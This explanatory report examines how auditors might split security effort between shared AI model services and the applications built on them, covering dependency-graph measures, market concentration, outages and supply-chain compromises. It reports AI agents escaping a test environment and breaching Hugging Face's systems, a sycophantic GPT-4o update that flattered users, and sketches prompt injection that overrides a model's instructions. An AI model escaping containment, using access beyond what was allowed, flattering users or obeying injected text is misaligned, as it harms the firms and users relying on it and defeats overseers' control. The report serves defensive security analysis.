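# Allocating security audit effort across shared AI services and dependent applications

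## Shared AI services, dependent applications and the limits of an audit

Companies that sell AI products often rent a model from a provider rather than build their own. They send it text over the internet and build software around its answers. A security flaw in such a product can be in the rented model or in the company's own software, and an auditor with limited time has to decide where to look.

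A provider's language model might serve three customers. A hospital uses it in an assistant that summarises patients' notes for doctors, a bank in a tool that extracts figures from loan documents, and a shop in a chatbot that answers questions about orders and can issue small refunds. An auditor has 100 working days to cover the model service and all three applications. Spending every day on the service might protect all three customers from its faults. Spending 33 days on each application would turn up faults that nobody can find at the provider, but would leave the service unexamined. With 3,000 customers instead of three, dividing the time evenly among the applications would leave about 16 minutes for each.

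Little published work addresses this exact problem. The closest evidence comes from studies of AI services, older software and engineering, and from abstract models of networks. Results from one of these fields may not hold in another.

### Services, applications and the graph between them

A *shared service* is a third-party AI model, or a supporting AI component such as a content filter, that many separate applications use. A *dependent application* is a product or internal system that relies on a shared service to work. A *dependency graph* shows each of them as a node, with an arrow from every provider to whatever relies on it. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of graph for the AI industry, though their nodes are organisations and their arrows also represent flows of chips, data and money. They use "descendants" for all the nodes reachable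 from a provider by following the arrows.

The *degree* of a node is its number of direct links; for a service, that is mainly the number of its direct dependents. A *hub* is a node with far more links than most others in its network. Degree is easy to count, but it can mislead because it leaves out indirect dependents. Suppose the shop bought its chatbot from a vendor that sells the same chatbot to 400 shops, instead of building it. The model service still has degree three (hospital, bank, vendor), but it now has 403 descendants. Such intermediaries are an ordinary part of the industry, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives them their own category, between the model providers and the firms that face users.

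The graph also depends on who draws it. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, give the example of a content-moderation service. An outside auditor may see it as an application, a developer who plugs it in sees one component, and the company that runs it sees several. The arrows can also form a loop, as when users' data flows back to improve the model that served them, and then "upstream" and "downstream" no longer have a clear meaning.

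The *pass-through rate* also matters to the auditor, but the graph does not contain it. It is the probability that a flaw in a shared service can be exploited in a given application despite that application's safeguards. Suppose a tester finds a phrase that makes the model ignore its instructions. Anyone can type it into the shop's chatbot, which has access to a refund tool, so the rate there might be 0.8. Someone attacking the bank would have to hide the phrase in a loan document, and a clerk checks the resulting figures, so the rate might be 0.2. The hospital's assistant takes questions only from staff, so its rate might be 0.05. With these invented numbers, a flaw in a service of degree three produces an expected 1.05 exploitable applications.

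There is some reason to expect rates below one. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) presents a method from researchers at Intel for finding weak points in AI systems. It argues that an attacker who controls something upstream can affect what depends on it only "indirectly and typically with a reduced capability". This is a working principle for analysts, not a measurement, and "typically" allows for exceptions such as applications with no safeguards.

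### What the auditor tests at each level

A security audit of the service and a security audit of an application have different objects.

| Level | Object of the test | A question from the example |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Model behaviour | Can an outsider's wording override a customer's instructions or draw out private data? |
| Service | Hosting | Can the shop's traffic reach the hospital's? |
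| Service | Credentials | Who holds the keys to the service, and what could a thief do with them? |
| Service | Updates | Who can release a new model version, and who checks it first? |
| Application | Prompts | Do the hospital's standing instructions to the model contain anything secret? |
| Application | Tools | Can the chatbot issue a refund that no order justifies? |
| Application | Permissions | Does the assistant act with the doctor's rights or with wider ones of its own? |
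| Application | Data access | Can the bank's tool open the files of other applicants? |
| Application | Output handling | Does other software run or store the model's text without checking it? |

Practitioners' guidance follows roughly this division. The *AI Testing Guide* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security advice, has separate chapters on testing applications, models, infrastructure and data. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues instead distinguish conventional flaws in the hardware and software around a model from AI-based ones, where an attacker manipulates the model or steals it or its training data. Both kinds can occur at either level, and attackers can chain them. For example, an attacker may use a code-injection bug to alter what a model reads and add a *prompt injection*, an instruction slipped into the material that the model processes.

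Prompt injection ranks first in the 2026 edition of OWASP's ten main risks for applications built on language models, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. It is followed by disclosure of sensitive information and then "excessive agency", which roughly means that a system has more power to act than its job requires. OWASP (2026) describes the list as grounded in thousands of real incidents. But an auditor cannot use it to work out how many of the 100 days to spend where, because it ranks risks rather than places to test. Excessive agency and careless handling of outputs arise mostly in the application, while poisoned training data is mostly a matter for the provider. Prompt injection involves both, since the provider determines how susceptible the model is and the application determines what happens after an injection succeeds.

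The application side of an audit has more to cover when the product is an *agent*, a model that takes actions through tools over many steps. OWASP's *AI security testing* then requires testers to also cover the tools, the software that coordinates them, the channels between agents and the state that persists during a session.

Some faults arise from how components interact. Neumann and Singh describe a company's mental-health chatbot to which an employee writes that they are feeling overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A rented AI service classifies the combined text as a crisis, a model writes a crisis response, and the employee's passing remark leads to a formal report, even though each component worked more or less as intended. A test of the model alone would leave out the database, and a test of the finished product might catch the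 unwarranted report but would not explain it. Neumann and Singh base their argument on a review of how people now audit language models and on illustrations like this one. They do not count how many flaws escape both kinds of audit, so the size of this gap is unknown.

### Who holds the 100 days

So far the auditor has been able to test any node. Real auditors cannot, and the choice looks different to each of them.

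A regulator comes closest to seeing the whole system. If the law allows it, a regulator can demand information from the provider and some of the application operators, and it has reason to care about everyone harmed, not just one firm's customers. Its view is still limited, since a bank supervisor has little to do with the shop or the hospital. Reporting rules may not fill the gap either. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", a category based on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk, so a flaw that only exposes loan files could fall outside it.

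A company that audits its suppliers has nearly the opposite view. The hospital can inspect every line of its own assistant, but it can examine the model service only through the service's answers and whatever documents the provider shares. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues report that buyers increasingly have little or no visibility into large parts of the systems behind the AI they use, and lack a process for quantifying the risk they inherit. Hopkins and colleagues note that large enterprise customers can have real influence over model providers, so the bank may get information that the shop will not. Even then, the bank has no particular reason to consider the benefit to the shop when it decides how hard to test.

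The terms of an engagement determine what an independent assessor can examine, and they may allow little. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days, or at most 18 person-days. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

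Goyal and colleagues tested trade-offs between an auditor's access and resources on AI models. They varied how much of the model's internals the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how large an analysis tool the auditor could train. Queries and computing power mattered more than internal access for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. Internal access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had reported a false response in place of the real one. None of the tasks was a search for security holes, and most of the models were small classifiers, so the exact trade-offs will not carry over to security audits. But in those audits too, *audit effort*, the testing time, money and expert attention an auditor can spend, is probably only partly interchangeable with access.

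### Common causes and contagion

A fault can harm many applications in two ways. In a *common-cause failure*, one fault harms them all because they all use the faulty part. For example, a provider's bad update can disrupt a hospital, a bank and a shop at the same time, though none of them passed anything to the others. In *contagion*, each newly compromised node can compromise more. For example, an attacker takes over the shop's chatbot and uses it to send a poisoned message to a wholesaler's ordering agent, which then forwards the message.

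Engineers distinguished failures with a shared cause from cascading failures well before AI services existed. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines common-cause failures as multiple failures of components "from shared root causes". The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262, as quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, explicitly excludes cascading failures from this category. Insurers make a similar distinction. In *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance*, Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues (2022) separate "idiosyncratic" risks, which are independent from firm to firm, from "systematic" risks, which come from a shared vulnerability such as common software, and "systemic" risks, which come from contagion or strategic interaction. They find ordinary actuarial mathematics well suited to modelling the first two, but contagion requires models of the network.

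Work on AI has adopted the distinction, mainly through finance. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents in financial markets, describes its setting as closest to common exposure. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, cover both mechanisms for a fleet of agents running on one model. A jailbreak or a bad update affects every agent at once, while a compromise of a single agent can spread through shared tools and credentials. Nagaraj and Lee prove theorems about an abstract fleet, using illustrative numbers, and they say that nobody has yet calibrated the results to real deployments.

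The line between contagion and common-cause failure is not always clear. Awiszus and colleagues classify attacks through suppliers as contagion, but under the definitions used here, an attack that compromises the model provider, harms its customers and spreads no further is a common-cause failure. The two can also reinforce each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes errors that spread because one agent accepts another's faulty output as valid, and notes that agents built on the same model tend to share blind spots, which makes them worse at catching such errors.

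The difference matters to an auditor because a common-cause failure can harm only the applications that use the faulty part, and securing the shop's chatbot against it does not protect the bank. Under contagion, securing the chatbot may also protect firms that have no dealings with the shop.

When applications fail from a shared cause rather than independently, the expected number of failures can stay the same while years with many failures become far more likely. Suppose 100 applications each fail in a given year with probability 0.1. The expected number of failures is 100 × 0.1 = 10 in either case. If the failures are independent, the variance is 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 and the standard deviation is 3, so nearly every year has between 4 and 16 failures. If one flaw in a shared service causes all the failures, with a pass-through rate of 1 everywhere, then either all 100 applications fail (probability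 0.1) or none does (probability 0.9). The variance is then 100² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 900 and the standard deviation is 30. A year with 20 or more failures occurs about once in 500 years if failures are independent and once in 10 years if they share this cause.

Most real cases will lie between independence and perfect correlation. If every pair of applications has the same correlation ρ, the variance for *n* applications with failure probability *p* is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]. For 100 applications with *p* = 0.1, a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 3 to 9.9.

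### What a service test covers and what it leaves out

This calculation does not on its own show that the auditor should go straight to the service, because the average number of failures is 10 either way. The correlation matters if harm grows faster than the number of failures, for example because patients can go to another hospital when one assistant is down but not when all of them are. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, its expected value is 109 units when failures are independent and 1,000 when they share a cause.

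The better argument for testing the service is that one repair there can protect many applications, including ones the auditor has never seen. Finding and fixing a single flaw that affects every application removes all 10 expected failures. If the faults are separate, the auditor needs 100 findings to achieve the same reduction, because fixing each one removes only a tenth of an expected failure.

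But a test of the service misses mistakes made by the applications' own developers. Even a thorough audit of the provider would not reveal that the hospital had given its assistant read access to every patient's record, or that the bank's tool wrote the model's text straight into a database. Suppose that of each application's 0.1 chance of failure, about 0.02 comes from the shared service and 0.08 from its own mistakes. A perfect audit of the service, with every flaw fixed, would then prevent only about 2 of the 10 expected failures, but it would also eliminate the one year in fifty in which all the applications fail together. Whether that is worth most of the 100 days depends on how many days such an audit takes and on the *marginal value* of a day in each place, meaning the reduction in expected loss from one more day of auditing there.

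## Measuring how concentrated the dependencies are

An auditor with 100 days of audit time needs to know how many applications depend on each service, but no public register lists these dependencies. Researchers have reconstructed parts of the dependency graph from news reports, software packages and traffic records. The measures they use to summarise the graph often give conflicting results because each reflects a different aspect of it.

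### What each measure counts

A researcher building a dependency graph has to choose what counts as a node (a company, a model or a software package) and what evidence is enough to draw an arrow between two nodes. The graph would differ depending on whether that evidence was news of a deal, a line of code that imports a package or a logged request.

In this example, a cloud company hosts the model service that supplies a hospital, a bank and a vendor whose chatbot runs in 400 shops. The main measures score these nodes as follows.

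| Node | Direct dependents | Descendants | Betweenness | PageRank (arrows reversed) | SpringRank height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | 1 | 404 | 0 | 250 | 3 |
| Model service | 3 | 403 | 403 | 293 | 2 |
| Vendor | 400 | 400 | 800 | 341 | 1 |
| Hospital | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One shop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

*Betweenness* is the number of shortest paths between other nodes that pass through a given node. The vendor lies on 400 paths from the host to the shops and 400 from the model service to the shops. The host scores zero because nothing is above it, even though its failure could reach everyone. Betweenness is therefore useful for finding intermediaries but poor at identifying the nodes where dependency chains begin.

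*PageRank*, which Google developed to rank web pages, gives a node a high score if other high-scoring nodes point to it. Each node starts with the same small score and passes on 85% of its score, split equally among its outgoing arrows. An auditor has to reverse the arrows first, so that applications pass their scores up to their providers. Otherwise, scores flow down to the customers, and the cloud host ranks last, below even the shops.

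*SpringRank* treats each arrow as a spring that pulls the provider toward a position exactly one step above its customer, and finds the heights that strain the springs least. A node's height shows how far upstream it is, but not how many others rely on it. The hospital and the vendor have the same height, though the vendor has 400 customers and the hospital has none.

Other measures describe a whole market. The *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* (HHI) is the sum of the squared market shares. Suppose four providers serve 50, 30, 15 and 5 of 100 applications. The HHI is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365. Its reciprocal is about 2.7, so the market is as concentrated as one with 2.7 equal providers. The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality, from 0 when all shares are equal to nearly 1 when one of many providers serves every application. In this example it is 0.375.

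If 16 new providers then arrive with one new application each, the HHI falls to 0.27 and 1/HHI rises to 3.7, so the market looks less concentrated. But the Gini coefficient nearly doubles, to 0.73, although none of the original providers has gained a customer. It rises because it measures inequality across all providers, and the newcomers add 16 providers with tiny shares. Shares that small hardly affect the HHI.

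### The AI industry as public documents describe it

Cen and colleagues mapped the AI industry from public documents, starting with 36 major model providers such as OpenAI, Google and Mistral. For each provider and each month from November 2022 to October 2026, their software ran Google searches that paired the provider's name with words like "partnership", "investment" and "licensing". It repeated the searches on three business and technology news sites. This produced more than 13,000 documents. A language model then read each document twice and recorded the type, direction and status of each relationship it found between two actors.

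The researchers dropped most of these records, including those about individual people, pure competition and relationships that had ended. About 100,000 records remained, with 15,406 different names. They merged names that belonged to the same organisation (DeepMind became Google) and removed actors with fewer than three records. They counted each type of tie between the same two actors at most once per month. The filtered graph has 4,520 actors and 37,472 edges.

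To test accuracy, they compared 50 random records with the original sources. In 45, the article's title, both names, the type of relationship and its status were all correct. One record listed a completed investment as a proposal. They could not check the other four because two links were dead, one page had changed and one article was in Russian. One error in 46 is a good result, but with such a small sample the true error rate could be as high as about 11%. The check did not cover the direction of the arrows, which the descendants and SpringRank measures depend on, and it could not measure how many relationships the searches had missed.

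The ranking of hubs changes with the measure. The figures below cover only *provision*, where one organisation supplies goods, services or access to another.

| Organisation | Degree | PageRank | Betweenness | Descendants within two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 426 | 0.0274 | 0.0722 | 1,019 |
| Microsoft | 331 | 0.0279 | 0.0509 | 952 |
| OpenAI | 311 | 0.0333 | 0.0418 | 852 |
| NVIDIA | 275 | 0.0111 | 0.0483 | 1,017 |
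| Anthropic | 236 | 0.0195 | 0.0292 | 924 |
| Amazon | 198 | 0.0102 | 0.0273 | 1,018 |
| Together AI | 78 | 0.0036 | 0.0083 | 877 |

Among the 15 organisations with the most links, OpenAI ranks first by PageRank, third by degree and only tenth by descendants. Together AI, which hosts open models for developers, has a quarter of OpenAI's links but reaches slightly more organisations in two steps. SpringRank produces a different list, headed by the chipmaker TSMC and followed closely by Groq and Crusoe, which supply chips and computing capacity. Counting only ties that involve models puts Together AI and Amazon at the top and buyers such as the US military and Apple at the bottom.

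An auditor should be careful with all of these columns. Degree includes what an organisation buys as well as what it sells, so Google may have fewer than 426 dependents. NVIDIA's low PageRank suggests that credit flowed along the arrows to customers, whereas an auditor needs it to flow to suppliers. Cen and colleagues also publish a wider ranking that adds investments, partnerships and other ties, but the provision-only ranking is safer to use because the wider one mixes arrows that run in opposite directions. A provision arrow runs from supplier to customer, but under their labelling rules, a "one-sided dependency" arrow runs from user to supplier, as when the chipmaker SK hynix uses NVIDIA's software.

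Even there, a descendant may not depend on the service. One path in the data runs from OpenAI to ByteDance, which gets access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft, and then to TikTok's American joint venture, which licenses ByteDance's recommendation algorithm. Each company on the path supplies something to the next, but a flaw in an OpenAI model has no obvious way to affect that algorithm.

### How concentrated the map is

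The AI model part of the graph contains 1,204 companies. Its HHI is 0.036, and 1/HHI is 27.6. If every company had the same number of links, the HHI would be about 0.0008, so the measured value is about 44 times that. The top tenth of companies hold 84.6% of the links. Among the parts that Cen and colleagues examined, only computing hardware is more concentrated, with an HHI of 0.054.

A tenth of the 1,204 companies is 120 companies, so the 84.6% does not mean that a handful of audits would cover the market. The shares behind the 27.6 belong to customers as well as suppliers, so it is not a count of providers. For these shares to add up to one, each link must be split between its two ends. A monopolist that took part in every link would then have a share of only one half, and the HHI would be little more than 0.25, compared with 1 in an ordinary calculation of market shares among suppliers.

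The choice of seeds also affects the result. All 15 of the organisations with the most links were seeds, in both the provision-only ranking and the wider one, so the researchers' software had searched for each one by name each month. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage is best around large model providers. They also take 27.6 being below 36, the number of seeds, as a sign of fairly good coverage. That is weak evidence, because a graph grown from 36 names will tend to have a few dozen heavily linked nodes whatever the real market looks like.

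The edges also don't measure use. Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in 48 months, with investment in all 48, partnership in 47 and provision in 39, so this pair alone contributes at least 134 edges. A hospital that has sent patients' notes to a model every day for four years without publicizing it may contribute none. Cen and colleagues say that weighting companies by revenue, for example, would probably show higher concentration.

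Their conclusion that concentration is rising even as the number of actors grows is harder to accept. They base it on the Gini coefficient, the top tenth's share and 1/HHI, which all trend roughly upward. But by their own definition, a higher 1/HHI means that the links are spread more evenly, so that measure contradicts the conclusion. The invented market above shows how a stream of small newcomers can raise both the Gini coefficient and 1/HHI. The top tenth also includes more companies as the total grows. The figures are therefore consistent with an industry that has gained many small players, and do not establish that the leaders have become more dominant.

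### Dependencies between software packages

Software dependencies can be measured without relying on press coverage. A *package* is a reusable piece of code that comes with a list of the other packages it needs, so researchers can read the dependencies directly from these lists. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reports 28,704 dependencies among 13,486 open-source packages related to language models, collected from PyPI and NPM, the main public collections of Python and JavaScript code.

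The largest hub is openai, the package programs use to send requests to OpenAI's models. It has 1,891 direct dependents and about 2,485 downstream packages in all. The data-analysis package pandas has 1,864 direct dependents, and transformers, a toolkit for running models, has 1,043. About 99.3% of packages have fewer than five.

Most dependency chains are short. The deepest dependency tree has nine steps, but the average depth is 1.59. For the five largest hubs, Hu and colleagues give an average maximum chain depth of 1.47. (They presumably averaged over many chains below each hub, since an average of five whole numbers would be a multiple of 0.2.) In a network like this, degree is a fair substitute for the number of descendants, since about three quarters of the openai package's descendants depend on it directly.

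Hu and colleagues also looked for *bridges*, packages that lie on many paths but have few links. One of the most extreme, language-model-toolkit, has a betweenness of 85,891 but only two links, so someone who ranked packages by degree would overlook it. But it can pass a flaw directly to at most two packages, so its betweenness alone is a weak reason to test it.

Across 180 known vulnerabilities traced through the network, an average of 142.1 packages were exposed at the second layer of dependency, but the median was 5, so a few hubs account for most of the average. One flaw in the transformers package could reach 1,336 packages, though a flawed package harms a project only if the project runs the flawed code.

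The exact figures are less reliable than the pattern. Hu and colleagues use "in-degree" and "out-degree" with opposite meanings in different sections, and some numbers differ slightly between their abstract and their text. A larger problem is that package data doesn't directly measure reliance on shared services. The hospital's private assistant is not in any public collection of code. A bug in the openai package is different from a flaw in OpenAI's models, and developers can use the same package to call other companies' services that accept requests in OpenAI's format.

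### Which models applications call

Records of which applications call which providers, and how often, would be better evidence than press coverage or code, but the largest providers do not publish them. One public substitute is data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. According to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), only 35.8% of applications there used two or more models in the latest month of data. The median application sent all its *tokens*, the small pieces of text that models process, to a single model.

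Measured concentration also depends on the unit. The same market consolidates when weighted by dollars rather than tokens, with concentration among model creators up by 72%. A security auditor may want a different unit altogether, because a cheap model that reads a million customer emails could expose more people than an expensive one that writes code for a small team.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes them as application developers who want the option to switch, and notes that large enterprises with negotiated contracts are absent. So the hospital and the bank are probably missing from the data.

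Open models complicate the count further, because several companies can host the same one. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of such hosting in late 2025, found that the number of hosts offering a model was a poor predictor of where traffic went. Hosts also differed in response time, the length of text they accepted and how they handled errors. An auditor's findings about how one host runs a model may not apply to another host.

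Surveys cover firms that are missing from OpenRouter's data. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. These shares total 168%, so many firms use more than one provider. That is compatible with the OpenRouter figures, since a bank can use three providers while each of its applications uses only one. The application is the more useful unit for an auditor, because a bank's contract with a second provider does not protect a loan tool that can call only one model.

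### What a count of links leaves out

Degree ignores applications' privileges and the harm that misusing them would cause. It gives equal weight to the arrows to the hospital's assistant and the shop's chatbot, although the assistant can read patients' records and the chatbot can issue small refunds.

In an invented example, one service supplies 300 shops, with a pass-through rate of 0.8 and a loss of $1,000 at each shop where an attacker exploits a flaw. The expected loss from one flaw is 300 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $240,000. Another service supplies three hospitals, with a pass-through rate of 0.05 and a loss of $10 million at each hospital where an attacker exploits a flaw, so the expected loss is 3 × 0.05 × $10 million = $1.5 million. The second service's expected loss is more than six times as large, although its degree is a hundredth of the first's. In practice, losses are much harder to estimate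 than links are to count.

Degree also does not show how easily an application could replace the service. Regulators consider this when they decide whether a provider is critical. A developer on OpenRouter may be able to switch models in minutes, while a hospital that has to validate a new model before doctors can use it might need months. Being able to switch helps most when a service stops working, and does little for a bank whose loan files have already leaked.

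Finally, rival services may run on the same cloud, and a graph that includes only models and applications would not show this. If five model services each have a fifth of the market, their HHI is 0.2, equivalent to five equal providers. But if four of them run on one cloud and the fifth on another, the HHI of the hosts is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, equivalent to about 1.5 equal hosts.

The data that Cen and colleagues collected include overlaps like this. OpenAI offers its models through Google Cloud, Meta has a $10 billion cloud contract with Google, and provision ties between Google and Anthropic appear in 34 separate months. The data do not show which data centre handles a particular customer's requests, so two services with a common supplier may still be physically separate.

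Hosting appears to be more concentrated than models. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three cloud providers accounted for 73% of all cloud providers that firms reported, while the top three model providers accounted for 44% of reported model providers. In the 2026 edition, three suppliers held 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026). The 2024 cloud category and the 2026 cloud and computing category may not match exactly, and the 2026 figure is based on self-reports from about 100 firms.

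A shared host weakens the protection that a backup provider offers. Suppose a bank uses two model services that each have a 2% chance of failing independently in a given month, and both run on the same cloud, which has a 1% chance of failing. A bank that knows only each service's overall failure rate, about 3%, and assumes the failures are independent would estimate about a 0.09% chance of losing both in the same month. The true chance is about 1.04%, nearly 12 times as high.

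The bank may be unable to discover this. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) call such links "hidden interactions" in *AI Supply Chains*. The developer of a component usually knows its direct suppliers, and perhaps their suppliers, but not how suppliers further up the chain are connected. 凤凰网 reported that in the 2026 survey of British financial firms, 24% said they had a deep understanding of their third-party AI systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances.

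## How one compromised service reaches many applications

An arrow in the dependency graph shows that an application relies on a service, but not how a problem with the service would affect the application. In past incidents, problems have spread in four ways. A service can stop responding, which leaves the application with an error message. Its model can change for the worse, through a mistake or tampering, and return worse answers. Attackers can compromise a software library or a *gateway* (a program that passes an application's requests on to models) and use it to deliver malicious code. They can also steal valid credentials that a service holds for its customers and use them to get into the customers' own systems.

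### Loss of availability

A service can go down without an attack. OpenAI traced one 40-minute ChatGPT outage to a change in its own traffic routing, which sent far more requests than intended to a small part of the available capacity. The overloaded machines failed or timed out despite existing safeguards. Engineers ended the outage by reversing the change.

When a shared model goes down, the applications that depend on it receive only errors or delays. A shop's chatbot stops responding, but the outage doesn't give anyone access to its refund tool. An application can keep working if it has a second model to call, and its users can manage without it if they can do the task by hand. A doctor, for example, can still read a patient's notes.

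On 3 September 2026, three of the largest providers had outages within the same few hours. The times below combine details from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

| Provider | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Cause the provider gave |
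|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| SpaceXAI (Grok) | 13:30 | About 17:00 | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT, Codex) | 14:43 | 15:17, with more errors until 16:55 | A routing error |

DukeGPT, an assistant that Duke University runs for its staff and students, was one of the dependent applications that had problems. Duke IT's *AI* (2026), the university's status notice, dates the first alert to 15:11 UTC, 28 minutes after OpenAI's routing error began. Eighteen minutes later, Duke added that Claude was having trouble too. Duke staff saw signs of recovery at 17:04 and closed the incident at 18:33, more than an hour and a half after OpenAI had closed its own.

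Many businesses keep a second provider as a fallback, but switching does little good when several providers fail at once, as Ticong pointed out in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026). It is still unclear whether these outages shared a cause. SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic had agreed earlier in the year to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, so a single failure there could have hit both Grok and Claude. Anthropic has not said whether this happened. OpenAI's routing error looks like a separate fault, and CircleID found no sign of a major incident at Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services or Cloudflare that morning.

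The overlap alone is weak evidence of a common cause. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives the providers' own uptime figures over 90 days as 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website, or about 8 and 13 hours of downtime. If those hours fell at random, both services would be down together for an average of about 2.8 minutes per 90 days (0.0036 × 0.006 × 2,160 hours). On 3 September, OpenAI's routing error alone overlapped with Claude's outage for 34 minutes, 12 times that average. But outages come in blocks, and one 34-minute overlap every three years would produce the same average. Grok's failure at the same time makes pure coincidence less likely, unless Grok and Claude failed together in Memphis.

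### Counting outages from user reports

Ookla runs Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises Ookla's analysis of 3.72 million American reports. The reports cover ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and two cloud services from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. Ookla counted a "disruption day" whenever a service received more than ten times its median daily number of reports. Across the four AI products, disruption days rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 16 in the fourth quarter and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

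Claude accounts for 39 of the 51 disruption days, probably in part because of how Ookla set the threshold. Claude received almost no reports until mid-July 2025, about 195 of the 471 days. The median is the 236th-lowest daily count, so for Claude it falls at about the 40th-quietest of the remaining 275 or so days. A disruption day for Claude therefore required only ten times the reports of a quiet day in its early growth, and its user base kept growing. ChatGPT received about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025, a volume its rivals rarely approached, but it had only two disruption days in the first quarter of 2026 because its usual volume is high. Without Claude, the total at least doubled, from at most 6 to 12.

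User reports also do not identify causes, and people may blame a chatbot for a failure in the cloud beneath it. Ookla points to failures that AI users could notice in Amazon's cloud on 20 October 2025 and Microsoft's on 29 October. On 3 September 2026, some people reported trouble with Gemini, although Google acknowledged no incident. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) gives more than 35,000 reports about ChatGPT from the United States that day and 2,800 from India. That ratio reflects the time of day and how many people use Downdetector, as well as how many lost access. The bank's loan tool calls a model directly, so its failures may produce no reports. Data theft leaves a service running normally, so it would not cause a disruption day.

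### A flawed or tampered model

A provider can harm its customers by releasing a worse model. An attacker who wants the same effect needs access to the provider's release process or to the place where customers download the model. The model then behaves differently in every application that takes the new version, but requests still succeed, so nothing looks broken. Developers can protect an application by keeping it on a fixed version and running their own tests before they switch. If they download the model, they can also check that the file matches the one its creator published. A bad update at one provider cannot reach an application that uses only another provider's model, though some attacks work on both models.

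In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began a full rollback three days later, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the routine tests before the release had looked good, and an auditor who relied on those tests would have passed the update too.

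The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is not known to have caused comparable harm, but it shows how a tampered model could spread. The agents were active from 9 to 13 July 2026, according to a timeline in Fortune (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

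Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets and applications it hosts, and it verified that its own published software was clean. These findings deserve more trust than a bare denial because its investigators had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. They had not yet established whether the breach had affected partners' or customers' data. The company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. OpenAI (2026) later said that its models had also entered four accounts at four other services during the incident, and that it had seen no evidence of wider harm to those services.

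Tampering has occurred on a smaller scale. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) scanned 972,546 public AI applications from the platforms Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope for security problems. They found backdoors in only 27, about one in 36,000, but some had lasted for more than a year and had spread through the platforms' cloning features. A developer who clones an application also copies its backdoor, and others can then clone that version.

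Copies also make recovery harder. When a company hosts the only copy of a model, it can return all its customers to an earlier version at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If thousands of developers have downloaded a tampered model, removing the original protects only those who have not downloaded it yet.

### A compromised library or gateway

Attackers can compromise the software that applications use to reach the model, rather than the model itself. They need access to publish a new version of that software, and applications must then install it. Their code then runs inside each application with that application's access to files and passwords.

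LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets a program call hundreds of models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the Python package collection. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the code searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent what it found to a domain the attackers had set up. Coopersmith's *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* (2026) reports that the second version's code ran every time Python started on the machine, so a program could trigger the theft without using LiteLLM.

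LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attackers got in through another compromised tool, Trivy, which the project's release process used to check software for security flaws. According to Integrity360, a security company, this was part of a wider campaign in which the same attackers released a self-propagating worm among JavaScript packages and compromised another security tool, both in the four days before they reached LiteLLM.

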